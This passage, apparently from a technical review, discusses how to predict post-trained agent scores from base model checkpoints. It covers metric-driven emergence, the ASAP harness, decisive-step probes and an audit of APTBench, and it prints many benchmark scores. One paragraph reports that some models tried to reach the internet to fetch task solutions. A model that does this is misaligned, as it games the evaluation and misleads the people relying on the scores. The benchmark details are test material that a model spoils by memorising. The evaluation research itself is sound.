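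"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to arrive suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved steadily with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. The original tests had been too small to show this, since a 500-item test cannot measure accuracy in steps smaller than 0.2%. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

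Agent benchmarks use the same kind of rule, since an otherwise good patch gets no credit if it fails one test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which each attempt has a continuous underlying score and the benchmark reports how often that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the underlying score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and its average starts three units below the threshold. Raising the average by one unit at a time moves the reported success rate from 0.13% to 2.3%, then 16%, then 50%. These three equal improvements multiply the success rate by about 17, 7 and 3.

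Later work accepts only part of this. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts each token on average. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, accuracy stayed at the guessing rate of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the loss reached that threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that such a change need not mean progress on the task.

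Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps that survived a change to a probability measure, on MMLU and on a test of common-sense questions. They describe performance with a formula that shows the floor plainly:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and B is the score at the floor. Every model with a loss above E scores B, so a model just short of the threshold gets the same score as one far from it. Snell and colleagues say there was no known method for predicting from such scores when, or whether, the ability would appear. Their proposal relies on fine-tuning, which makes the ability appear in weaker models.

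They also point out that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a nearly correct patch doesn't fix the bug. Switching to a smoother measure helps only if it predicts the all-or-nothing score, which it may not. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of wrong tokens correlated poorly with exact answers. A similar measure was so loosely related to exact answers that converting it to an exact-answer score would be too noisy to be useful.

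In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token on simple prompts, such as one that repeats an earlier sequence, during single training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models. The probability stayed very small for a long stretch of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the model's random initialisation, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. When the team imposed the attention patterns of 16 components from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, most of the improvement appeared at once, so the earlier checkpoint evidently already had much of the remaining machinery.

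Single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters are very different from software agents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that jumps come only from the scoring. The two findings may be partly compatible, because an average over many small skills that each appear abruptly at different times can look smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

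This dispute concerns larger or longer-trained models, and none of these experiments follows an agent through post-training. Still, the two sides would explain a base checkpoint's zero score differently. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about agent tasks, the model has probably been gaining skill that a finer measure would reveal, but if their critics are right, it may still lack something the tasks require. Multiplying the score would give the same prediction in both cases.

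### When a multiplier is defensible

Multipliers can be reasonable when both scores are well away from 0% and 100%, the harness and tasks stay the same, and the models belong to one family.

Multiplying a base score by a factor is reliable only if the score comes from enough successes. The relative error of a small success rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so 25 successes leave an error of about 20% and 100 successes about 10%. Multiplying can also push a higher score past 100%. If one checkpoint went from 40% to 80%, a sibling at 55% cannot also double. A log-odds shift is therefore safer than a factor even in the middle of the range, unless the new base score is close to the one that supplied the factor.

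Changing the harness alone can change the multiplier. Qwen's base scores from three set-ups give multipliers of 3.4, 2.0 and 1.8 against the same post-trained score. An evaluator who took the multiplier from one harness and the base score from another could be wrong by almost a factor of two, even for the same model.

The models should also share their pretraining data and go through the same post-training, because the multiplier partly measures how unfamiliar the base model is with agent work. Qwen's multiplier would be far too low for a checkpoint whose pretraining data contained few tool calls. The method probably works best for two neighbouring checkpoints from the same pretraining run, one at 20% and the next at 25%, which the developer will post-train in the same way. Even then, a new ability could emerge suddenly between the two, so the developer should check the estimate against the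 post-trained result.

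## Experiments that adapt the harness to a base model

If a base checkpoint fails mostly because it cannot operate the harness, a different harness alone should raise its score. Qin and colleagues, from Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested this in October 2026 with a method they call ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). They rewrote the text that the model reads and continues, without changing the model's parameters. None of their six base models scored zero on any of three benchmarks.

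### How ASAP works

An ordinary harness sends the model a system prompt of instructions and a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. ASAP drops both and gives the model a plain text document that looks like a log of someone working at a terminal. The model writes the next piece of the log.

Each step in the log consists of a Markdown heading, a few lines of reasoning in prose, a shell command inside XML tags, and the command's output inside another pair of tags. The model writes the reasoning and the command in one generation. When it closes the command tag, the harness stops it, runs the command, adds the output to the log and starts the next step. Stopping the model there keeps it from inventing the command's output, which base models often did with NVIDIA's early bridge.

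A base model is unlikely to start such a log when given only a bug report. ASAP therefore begins each task with a reference prefix, the first three steps of a stronger model's attempt at the same task. Qin and colleagues picked each prefix at random from recordings by three post-trained models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7) and gave every base model the same prefix for a given task. The steps might list the repository's files or open a few that look relevant. The team checked that the prefixes did not reveal the solution. In early trials, some longer prefixes included parts of the human fix, so the team stopped at three steps.

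ASAP also gives a model one chance to recover from each of two common failures. If the model submits before changing any source file, the harness rejects the submission and adds a hint to edit at least one file. If the model submits again without an edit, the harness accepts the empty patch. If the model repeats a command, the harness skips the repeat and adds a hint to try a different approach. Another such loop ends the attempt. The hints contain nothing specific to the task. Each attempt can last up to 30 steps, with up to 2,048 tokens per step.

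### Scores of the six base models

Qin and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. For SWE-bench Verified they adapted two open-source harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The "All 8" columns give how many of the 500 tasks a model solved in every run.

| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | All 8 | OpenHands pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 70 |
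| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 | 51 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 0 |

On the other two benchmarks, "All 8" is out of 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 830 for BrowseComp-Plus.

| Base model | Terminal-Bench pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | All 8 | BrowseComp-Plus pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | All 8 |
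|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 25.8 | 41.6 | 10 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.7 | 44.9 | 11 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8 | 30.3 | 10 | 20.5 | 34.9 | 54 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 6 | 23.3 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.8 | 20.2 | 5 | 17.4 | 32.9 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.5 | 20.2 | 4 | 14.6 | 30.7 | 20 |

Even the lowest score, 4.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B in OpenHands, represents 160 successes in 4,000 attempts, enough to measure the rate reasonably well. The two SWE-bench harnesses rank the models in almost the same order. The top two swap places, and so do the bottom two, but the scores within each pair are close in both harnesses. Each model's score can differ much more between harnesses. Qwen3.5-9B gains 11 points in OpenHands, and Qwen3-30B-A3B loses nearly half its score.

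Model size explains little of the ranking. MiMo-V2.5-Base has 310 billion parameters, according to Xiaomi, about nine times as many as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but the two models' scores never differ by more than five points.

Pass@8 and the number of tasks solved in all eight runs together distinguish occasional from reliable success. GLM-4.5 solved 41% of the SWE-bench tasks at least once in SWE-agent but only four tasks in all eight runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved no SWE-bench task in all eight runs, but on Terminal-Bench it solved 18 of the 89 tasks at least once and five of those in all eight. Terminal-Bench evidently includes a few tasks that are easy even for a weak base model, and these help keep the model's score above the floor.

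Even when base models score above the floor, a single multiplier does not reliably predict their post-trained scores. Yu and colleagues list a post-trained score of 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Gemma 4 26B, 7.3 times its base score of 7.1% in SWE-agent. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the post-trained score of 69.2% is only 2.0 times the base score of 34.2%. A single log-odds shift does not fit both models either. The shift that matches Qwen's gain would raise Gemma to 25%, less than half its actual post-trained score. Some of the mismatch may arise because different teams measured the post-trained scores in different harnesses.

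### What the format and the prefix contribute

Qin and colleagues tested how much the log format matters by running the two strongest models on a random 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each, with the same information in four formats. Post-trained models usually make tool calls in JSON, a strict notation for structured data.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) |
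|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.3 | 13 | 14.7 | 30 |
| Markdown only | 21.7 | 35 | 30.7 | 47 |
| XML only | 27.0 | 38 | 38.0 | 52 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0 | 50 | 42.0 | 59 |

Qwen scores almost eight times as high with the mixed format as with JSON, a larger factor than the sixfold gain that ARC Evals measured from GPT-4's post-training. Qwen's knowledge of programming is the same in both runs. MiMo's score rises by a factor of less than three, so an unsuitable format also distorts comparisons between models. MiMo scores more than three times as high as Qwen with JSON, but only about a quarter higher with the mixed format.

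The prefix matters less. With no prefix, Qwen solved 24.0% of the same 100 tasks and MiMo 28.0%. A one-step prefix raised the scores to 27.7% and 32.0%, and a three-step prefix raised them to 33.0% and 42.0%. The team then had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, write a new set of three-step prefixes. Pass@1 rose slightly, to 34.0% for Qwen and 44.3% for MiMo, while pass@3 fell by two and three points, respectively. Differences that small on 100 tasks could be chance.

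NVIDIA's researchers had similar problems with their bridge. It adds a line at the end of the transcript asking for exactly one edit, then opens the model's turn with a label for a tool call, but this didn't stop models from continuing in prose. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by writing the first characters of the action themselves, so that prose was no longer a natural continuation. In a trial on eight tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming problems, this raised the share of outputs with a readable action from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the repository from 10% to 27%.

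Small choices in the bridge had large effects. When the team put the request for an edit after the tool-call label instead of before it, only 12% of outputs contained a readable action. A limit of 512 tokens per output cut off 95% of outputs in the middle of a command, and doubling the limit raised the readable share from 68% to 80%. Having the model write a short plan before each action lowered the readable share from 56% to 38%. In ASAP, the model also reasons before every command but still does well. Neither group published a test of the other's layout, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

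The best format can also change as a model trains. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model, tracked scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, under several prompting formats. The formats' ranking changed between checkpoints, so the team used each checkpoint's highest score across the formats. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability a little, but for a model near the floor, that error is much smaller than mistaking the effect of an unfamiliar format for a lack of skill.

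### Base and post-trained behaviour

Because base models now complete whole attempts, Qin and colleagues could compare how base and post-trained versions of the same models behaved on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the share of attempts in which each behaviour occurred, except for the re-edit row, which covers what models did after a test failed.

| Behaviour (%) | Qwen3.5-35B base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | Post-trained |
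|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid source edit | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid re-edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Changed exactly the files in the human fix | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

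Qin and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. The base models had ASAP's format, prefixes and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent. SWE-agent may not have suited every model, either. Post-trained Qwen solved 49.4% of the tasks with it, about 20 points below the score that Yu and colleagues list for the model.

The largest differences seem to come late in an attempt. Base models edit files and run tests in most of their attempts, but after a failed test they make a valid new edit only about half as often as their post-trained versions do. The chain model of independent steps leaves out recovery from errors, which seems to account for part of the gap here.

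Base Qwen also often failed to submit its work. It submitted in 20.6% of attempts but solved the task in 34.2%. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least about 40% of its successes were never submitted, and the harness must have collected the patch when the attempt ended for another reason. If the harness had ignored unsubmitted work, Qwen would have scored at most 20.6%.

The two base models have similar scores but fail in different ways. On the 100-task sample, with 300 attempts each, MiMo left an empty patch 101 times and Qwen 73 times. MiMo also ended in a loop of repeated commands 24 times, compared with 9 for Qwen. When MiMo did change the code, its patch was correct 63% of the time, compared with 44% for Qwen. Qwen's failed patches were larger, with a median of 16 changed lines against MiMo's 11, and more of them broke something that had worked (44 against 20). Qin and colleagues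 found that Qwen often edited the wrong layer of the code or implemented only part of the required behaviour, while MiMo tended to keep exploring without making an edit.

These counts can roughly test the gate model, which splits a score into the chance of operating the harness and the chance of solving the task once that works. For this test, an attempt passes the gate if it ends with a non-empty patch. Across all 500 tasks, 44% of base Qwen's non-empty patches and 58% of base MiMo's were correct. If post-training had reduced empty patches as much as it did but left the share of correct non-empty patches unchanged, Qwen would have scored about 38% and MiMo about 57%. The post-trained models scored 49% and 74%.

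Fewer empty patches would therefore explain about half of MiMo's gain and a little over a quarter of Qwen's. These shares are probably too high, because attempts that end with an empty patch are likely to be on harder tasks, where a patch would succeed less often. The remaining gain came from better patches, although the change of harness may have contributed. Patch quality put the two models in the right order and suggested a wider gap between them than their base scores did, but two models are too few to show that this holds in general.

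### Qwen in both studies

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only checkpoint that both groups ran from the start of a task, and it scored far higher in ASAP than the 20.2% NVIDIA measured. Adapting the harness therefore appears to have nearly doubled the score, and the five checkpoints NVIDIA measured at zero might have scored well above zero in ASAP.

The ablations weaken that conclusion. NVIDIA gave Qwen no part of a recorded attempt, so the fairest comparison is with ASAP without a prefix, where Qwen scored 24.0% on the 100-task sample. A sample that small has a margin of error of at least five points, so this result is compatible with NVIDIA's 20.2%. ASAP's format and hints may therefore have helped Qwen little more than NVIDIA's set-up did, and most of the improvement may have come from the prefix and the choice of harness. Qwen evidently did far better in NVIDIA's set-up than in ASAP's JSON variant,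 where it scored 4.3%.

A set-up that suits Qwen may still fail with other models, since MiMo and Qwen reacted quite differently to the same change of format. The five zeros could mean that those checkpoints handle the text format badly or that they lack agent skill, and Qwen's scores are not enough to tell which.

### How much help the prefix gives

The prefix comes from a much stronger model working on the same task, so it might complete part of the task for the base model. In the successful attempt at the Django username task described earlier, the first two steps find and open the faulty file, leaving only a two-line edit. A prefix with those two steps would contain no code from the fix but still remove much of the difficulty. Yu and colleagues note that the step that solves a task in SWE-bench Verified often comes early, so three steps are a larger share of the work than they would be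 on a benchmark with longer tasks. The models that wrote the prefixes may also have memorized some of the fixes in training, as OpenAI found with the frontier models it checked, and so go straight to the right file.

In the ablation, which covered only Qwen and MiMo, removing the prefix lowered their scores by 9 and 14 points, so most of each score does not depend on it. The prefix could produce this gain without leaking hints. In the chain model, a model that gets 90% of its steps right improves by a factor of 1.37 when three steps are completed for it, and Qwen improved by a factor of 1.38. MiMo's factor of 1.5 would correspond to getting about 87% of its steps right.

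The weaker models are a greater concern because Qin and colleagues did not publish a run without prefixes for them. If the prefix raises every score by about the same proportion, Gemma would still solve about 5% of the SWE-bench tasks without it, but if the prefix adds about the same number of points to each score, Gemma would solve none. For the two weakest models, the claim that no base model scores at the floor therefore depends on help from a stronger model.

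The published ablations do not include a prefix from an unrelated task. Such a prefix would show the log format without pointing to the right file, so comparing it with the normal prefix would separate the two kinds of help. The second set of prefixes does not separate them, because GLM-5.3-Flash also wrote that set for the same tasks and probably opened many of the same files.

Qin and colleagues checked whether models fetched answers from the internet. In 144 of 24,000 attempts, the model tried to reach the network, and in 17 of those it seemed to be looking for the solution. Counting all 17 as failures would lower any model's pass@1 by at most 0.23 points. This check cannot detect a fix that a base model memorized during pretraining.

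### Earlier exposure to agent data

Another objection is that the pretraining data for ASAP's models may have included transcripts of agents doing tasks. ASAP would then be drawing out a skill that the developers had deliberately taught, and a checkpoint trained only on ordinary text might still score zero.

The developers' documents do not make clear whether these base models received only pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as "pre-trained only", but adds that it trained the markers that open and close a chat turn so that others could fine-tune the model with less compute. The checkpoint has therefore presumably seen some chat-formatted text, although ASAP uses no chat template. On the page for the 9-billion-parameter version, a user noted that the model card listed both pretraining and post-training as the training stage, and asked Qwen whether that checkpoint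 had received any tool-use or agent training. The question had no reply as of July 2026.

Xiaomi's documents are also ambiguous. The model card, *MiMo V2.5*, puts agent data in a fine-tuning stage after pretraining, which should mean that the base version never saw it. But in that same stage, Xiaomi also lengthened the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), starting from 32,000 tokens, and it lists the base version with a window of 256,000. The base checkpoint may therefore come from partway through fine-tuning, or Xiaomi may have lengthened its window separately.

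NVIDIA's Nemotron models, three of the five checkpoints that scored zero, are a clearer case. Singhal and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, write that the Nemotron pretraining corpus contains almost no agent interactions. This fits the idea that exposure to agent data determines whether a model scores above zero.

Still, exposure to agent recordings cannot be the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues also ran ASAP on checkpoints of a model they had pretrained themselves, so they knew what was in the data. The model solved 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before it was trained on any agent recordings, and 27% after the stage that introduced them along with longer texts. A checkpoint can evidently score above the floor without agent data, at least with a prefix and after some training on question-and-answer text, but it scores much higher with that data.

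Qin and colleagues did not test any of the five checkpoints that scored zero, so how those checkpoints would do in ASAP is unknown. Nemotron Nano would be particularly useful to test because it has the lowest post-trained score of the five and little agent data in its pretraining. The closest evidence so far comes from NVIDIA's own bridge. When Yu and colleagues gave each checkpoint a recorded attempt up to the step before the fix, all five solved some of the tasks.

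## Probes built from recorded solutions

An evaluator can go further than ASAP's three-step prefix by giving the base model everything a stronger model did before the step that fixes the bug. The base model then only has to supply or recognise that step. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues built three such tests, which they call probes, and ran them on ten base checkpoints.

The probes rest on an idea called the coverage principle. Post-training largely makes a model's better behaviour more frequent, so a promising checkpoint should already assign good actions a reasonable probability, even if it rarely takes them. If that is right, an evaluator can measure this probability directly, without needing the checkpoint to complete a whole task.

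### Finding the decisive step

The team first collected successful trajectories. Three strong post-trained models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness. For each success, a program replays the attempt in a fresh copy of the task's environment and runs the task's own tests on the code as it stood after a given step. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

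T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1}

C is the set of steps that changed the code, P≤T is the combined patch after step T, and V is 1 if that patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Yu and colleagues call the action at step T* the golden action. It comes from a real agent, not from the human fix, and the tests confirm that it solves the task from that point.

How much the base checkpoint must do at the decisive step depends on how the recorded agent divided the job. In the Django username task, an agent might correct one of the two faulty classes at step three and the other at step four. If the tests cover both classes, step four is decisive, and the checkpoint has a finished repair of the same fault a few lines away. If the agent corrects both classes in one edit, the checkpoint must write the whole fix.

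Running the test suite is the slowest part, so the program uses a binary search instead of testing every step. It checks that the final code passes, then tests a step in the middle, and keeps halving the range. With 16 code-changing steps, this takes about five test runs. The search relies on a patch continuing to pass once it has passed. If an agent fixed the bug, broke it again and repaired it, the search could land on the second repair, which would still be usable because the tests fail just before it and pass just after it.

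### The probability of the recorded action

The first probe measures how likely the checkpoint finds the golden action, given everything that came before it. The unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier text)

The sum runs over the tokens of the action, and B is the action's length in bytes. A lower value means the checkpoint assigns the action a higher probability. Dividing by bytes makes the values comparable across models that tokenize text differently.

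On the SWE-bench Pro trajectories, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored 0.092 bits per byte and Nemotron Nano 0.149. Over a 400-byte action, these scores total about 37 and 60 bits, so Qwen gives the exact text a probability about seven million times higher. The probe has no floor, because every checkpoint gets a finite value, even one that could never produce a valid tool call.

Much of an agent's action is packaging, such as the braces, quotation marks and field names around a tool call. Yu and colleagues gave all ten checkpoints the same plain-text layout and left the packaging out of the sum, counting only the prose, the tool's name and its arguments. In terms of the gate model, the probe no longer tests part of the skill of operating the harness. The change improved the ranking on all three sets of trajectories, and most on SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive step often comes early. The team's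 explanation is that the prompt contains few earlier calls at that point, so a checkpoint gives the format a low probability.

The team also compared using only the decisive step with averaging over every step of the trajectory. The decisive step alone gave a rank correlation of 0.964 with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with 0.915 for the all-step average. The gain came mainly from two pairs of models that the all-step average put in the wrong order.

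### Choosing between patches

A patch that differs from the correct one by a single character can fail even though the checkpoint gives it almost the same probability. The second probe therefore tests whether the checkpoint can pick the golden action from four options. To get plausible wrong options, the team had seven other post-trained models act from the same point in the trajectory and kept the actions that failed the tests.

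The checkpoint reads the trajectory and all four options and answers with a letter. Models tend to favour certain letters, so the program asks each question four times and rotates the options, which puts every option under every letter once. It then averages:

score(option) = ¼ × Σ p(letter the option had in ordering r | prompt)

Each option's score is a sum over the four orderings, and the option with the highest score counts as the answer. In the main version, the checkpoint writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. The DeepSWE set has 756 questions, balanced so that always picking the longest option earns 25%.

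This test also has a floor, at chance. Random guessing on 756 questions would usually score between 22% and 28%. Nemotron Nano scored 28.7%, just above that range, while the best checkpoint, Tencent's Hy3 Preview, scored 50.8%. The probe probably could not distinguish Nano from a considerably weaker model.

Yu and colleagues also tried dropping the letters and taking the option with the lowest bits per byte as the answer. On DeepSWE, all ten checkpoints then scored between 26.2% and 28.3%, hardly better than guessing. Although bits per byte ranked the checkpoints almost correctly in the first probe, it barely distinguished working patches from failing ones. The first probe therefore probably measures general command of code and agent transcripts, which correlates with later success, more than knowledge of the particular fix.

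Models learn during training to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that small models' scores on these questions fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next early in pretraining. The scores rose more steadily when the team instead compared the probability the model assigned to each full answer as a continuation of the question. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test, this method raised the rank correlation between a one-billion-parameter model's score and its amount of training from 0.382 to 0.778.

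This is the opposite of NVIDIA's result, probably because the models differ in strength. Nano, the weakest of NVIDIA's ten models, was the only one that gained nothing from letters on the SWE-bench Verified questions. A developer following a single pretraining run may therefore need to change the question format partway through.

### Continuing from just before the fix

In the third probe the checkpoint has to write code. The harness replays the trajectory up to the decisive step, and the checkpoint takes over for at most three steps. The harness then collects the patch and runs the tests. Any patch that passes counts, whether or not it resembles the recorded one. With K continuations for each of N trajectories, the score is

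pass@K = (1/N) × (number of trajectories with at least one passing continuation)

The team used 120 DeepSWE trajectories and 98 from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the results alongside the post-trained scores on SWE-bench Verified and the multiple-choice scores on DeepSWE, all as percentages.

| Base checkpoint | Post-trained score | Multiple choice, DeepSWE | Pass@32, DeepSWE | Pass@16, SWE-bench Verified | Pass@32, SWE-bench Verified |
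|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Hy3 Preview | 78.0 | 50.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.3 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 62.2 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 70.7 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 68.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 69.2 | 38.8 | 25.0 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron Super | 60.5 | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.0 | 58.2 |
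| GLM 4.5 Air | 57.6 | 35.6 | 10.8 | 42.9 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 48.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 38.8 | 28.7 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 35.7 |

The five DeepSeek and Nemotron checkpoints that all scored zero when given only the task statement score between 36% and 84% on SWE-bench Verified with these probes. They evidently could write many of the fixes once someone else had found where to make them and set up the format. On the harder DeepSWE tasks, Nano is close to zero again, solving three of 120 tasks in 32 tries each. GLM 4.5 Air and Gemma each solve 13.

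More attempts do not always improve the ranking. On DeepSWE, the rank correlation with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 0.915 at K = 8 to 0.952 at K = 16 and then stayed level. On the SWE-bench Verified trajectories, it was 0.988 at both K = 8 and K = 16 but fell to 0.906 at K = 32. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to a ceiling effect, since the best models were nearing the test's upper limit and Nemotron Ultra had caught up with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

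The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. Between K = 16 and K = 32, nine of the checkpoints gained six to nine points, while Ultra gained 15. All three pairs that this version puts in the wrong order involve Ultra. A ceiling can hold back the leader but can't raise another model's score, so something particular to Ultra's run, or luck, may also have contributed. Either way, K is most useful when scores fall in the middle of the scale, so the right K depends on how hard the trajectories are.

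### How well the probes rank the ten checkpoints

The next table gives rank correlations between measurements on the base checkpoints and the scores of their post-trained versions. All three probes use DeepSWE trajectories, so their tasks don't come from either target benchmark. The other rows are ordinary coding tests that a base model can take without a harness.

| Measurement on the base checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
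|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Multiple choice between patches | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Pass@32 from before the decisive step | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-I | 0.394 | 0.201 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |

The ordinary tests vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, RepoBench XFirst does nearly as well as the multiple-choice probe. CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts what a program will print, follows at some distance, and HumanEval ranks the models backwards. Yu and colleagues point out that a developer could not have known in advance which of these tests to trust.

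The two probes that need no sampling lose accuracy on Terminal-Bench, mostly because of two models. Kimi K2 ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma ranks ninth and sixth. The team argues that the two benchmarks rank these models differently and that the probes match the ranking on the benchmark they were built from. An evaluator using the probes to predict performance on terminal tasks would still have misjudged both models. The team suggests adding trajectories from terminal tasks but did not test this. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in nine programming languages, agreement was as good or better for two of the three probes, with 0.976 for bits per byte, 0.927 for multiple choice and 0.945 for pass@32.

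The differences between rows near the top of the table mean little, because there are only ten models. The rank correlation comes from the differences d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For ten models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 990, so a correlation of 0.964 means that the squared rank differences add up to 6. Three swaps between neighbouring models would give that sum. The sum is 28 for RepoBench and 22 for the multiple-choice probe, a gap that would close if one or two models were ranked differently.

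The team publishes no confidence intervals. A standard approximation for ten models puts the 95% interval at about 0.84 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.964, 0.51 to 0.97 for 0.867, and 0.40 to 0.96 for 0.830. The interval for HumanEval is −0.83 to 0.33, so its backwards ranking could be due to chance. It is quite safe to say that the probes are related to post-trained scores and that HumanEval is a poor guide to them. The evidence that the multiple-choice probe and RepoBench really differ is weak.

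The results also depend on which trajectories are used. With SWE-bench Pro as the source, bits per byte still reached 0.96, but pass@32 dropped to 0.83 and multiple choice to 0.61, well below RepoBench. For DeepSWE, an appendix lists somewhat lower values than the main text for multiple choice (0.80) and pass@32 (0.93). Bits per byte is the most stable of the three probes across sources, and it takes by far the least compute because the checkpoint reads the text only once.

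### APTBench and its faulty questions

Qin and colleagues cut up recorded solutions into questions before NVIDIA did. Their APTBench, published in October 2025, has 3,727 questions on software work and 2,255 on web research.

The software questions cover setting up repositories and fixing bugs. For setup, the team took 489 repositories that accompany machine-learning papers and had a language model turn each set of installation instructions into a list of steps. The base model must choose the correct list from several, where the wrong lists have steps missing, added or out of order. It must also write the next command, matching the original exactly. For bug fixing, the model reads part of a recorded attempt and chooses what the agent planned next, with plans from later steps as the wrong options. In other questions, it picks the faulty piece of code, the patch that works, or the right test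 for the bug.

The 14 base models' average scores ranged from 22.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) to 52.6% (Kimi K2) on the software part and from 25.1% to 66.4% on the research part. Some types of question barely separated the models. All 14 scored between 22% and 34% on the bug-locating questions, which have four options, and between 21% and 29% on the 1,060 questions about tests. The team had avoided a floor effect by not running whole tasks, but it reappeared on these questions, where scores were near the level of guessing.

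One model, GLM-4.5, scored 0.00% on writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0%. GLM-4.5 did as well as any of the models on writing set-up commands, so the zero looks more like a fault in the format or the pipeline than a missing skill. The zero put GLM-4.5 below GLM-4.5-Air on the software average, but GLM-4.5 would have come out ahead if the two had scored the same on that item.

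Qin and colleagues report that the averages track the post-trained versions' SWE-bench Verified scores much better than general tests do. For example, six models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out questions with very long prompts strengthened the relationship, perhaps because some base models handle long texts badly.

When Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions, they judged 727 of them, or 43.2%, invalid, meaning that the official answer was wrong or was not the only right one. The rate differed a great deal by type:

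| Type of question | Questions | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the working patch | 232 | 27.2% |
| Choose the next plan | 243 | 33.3% |
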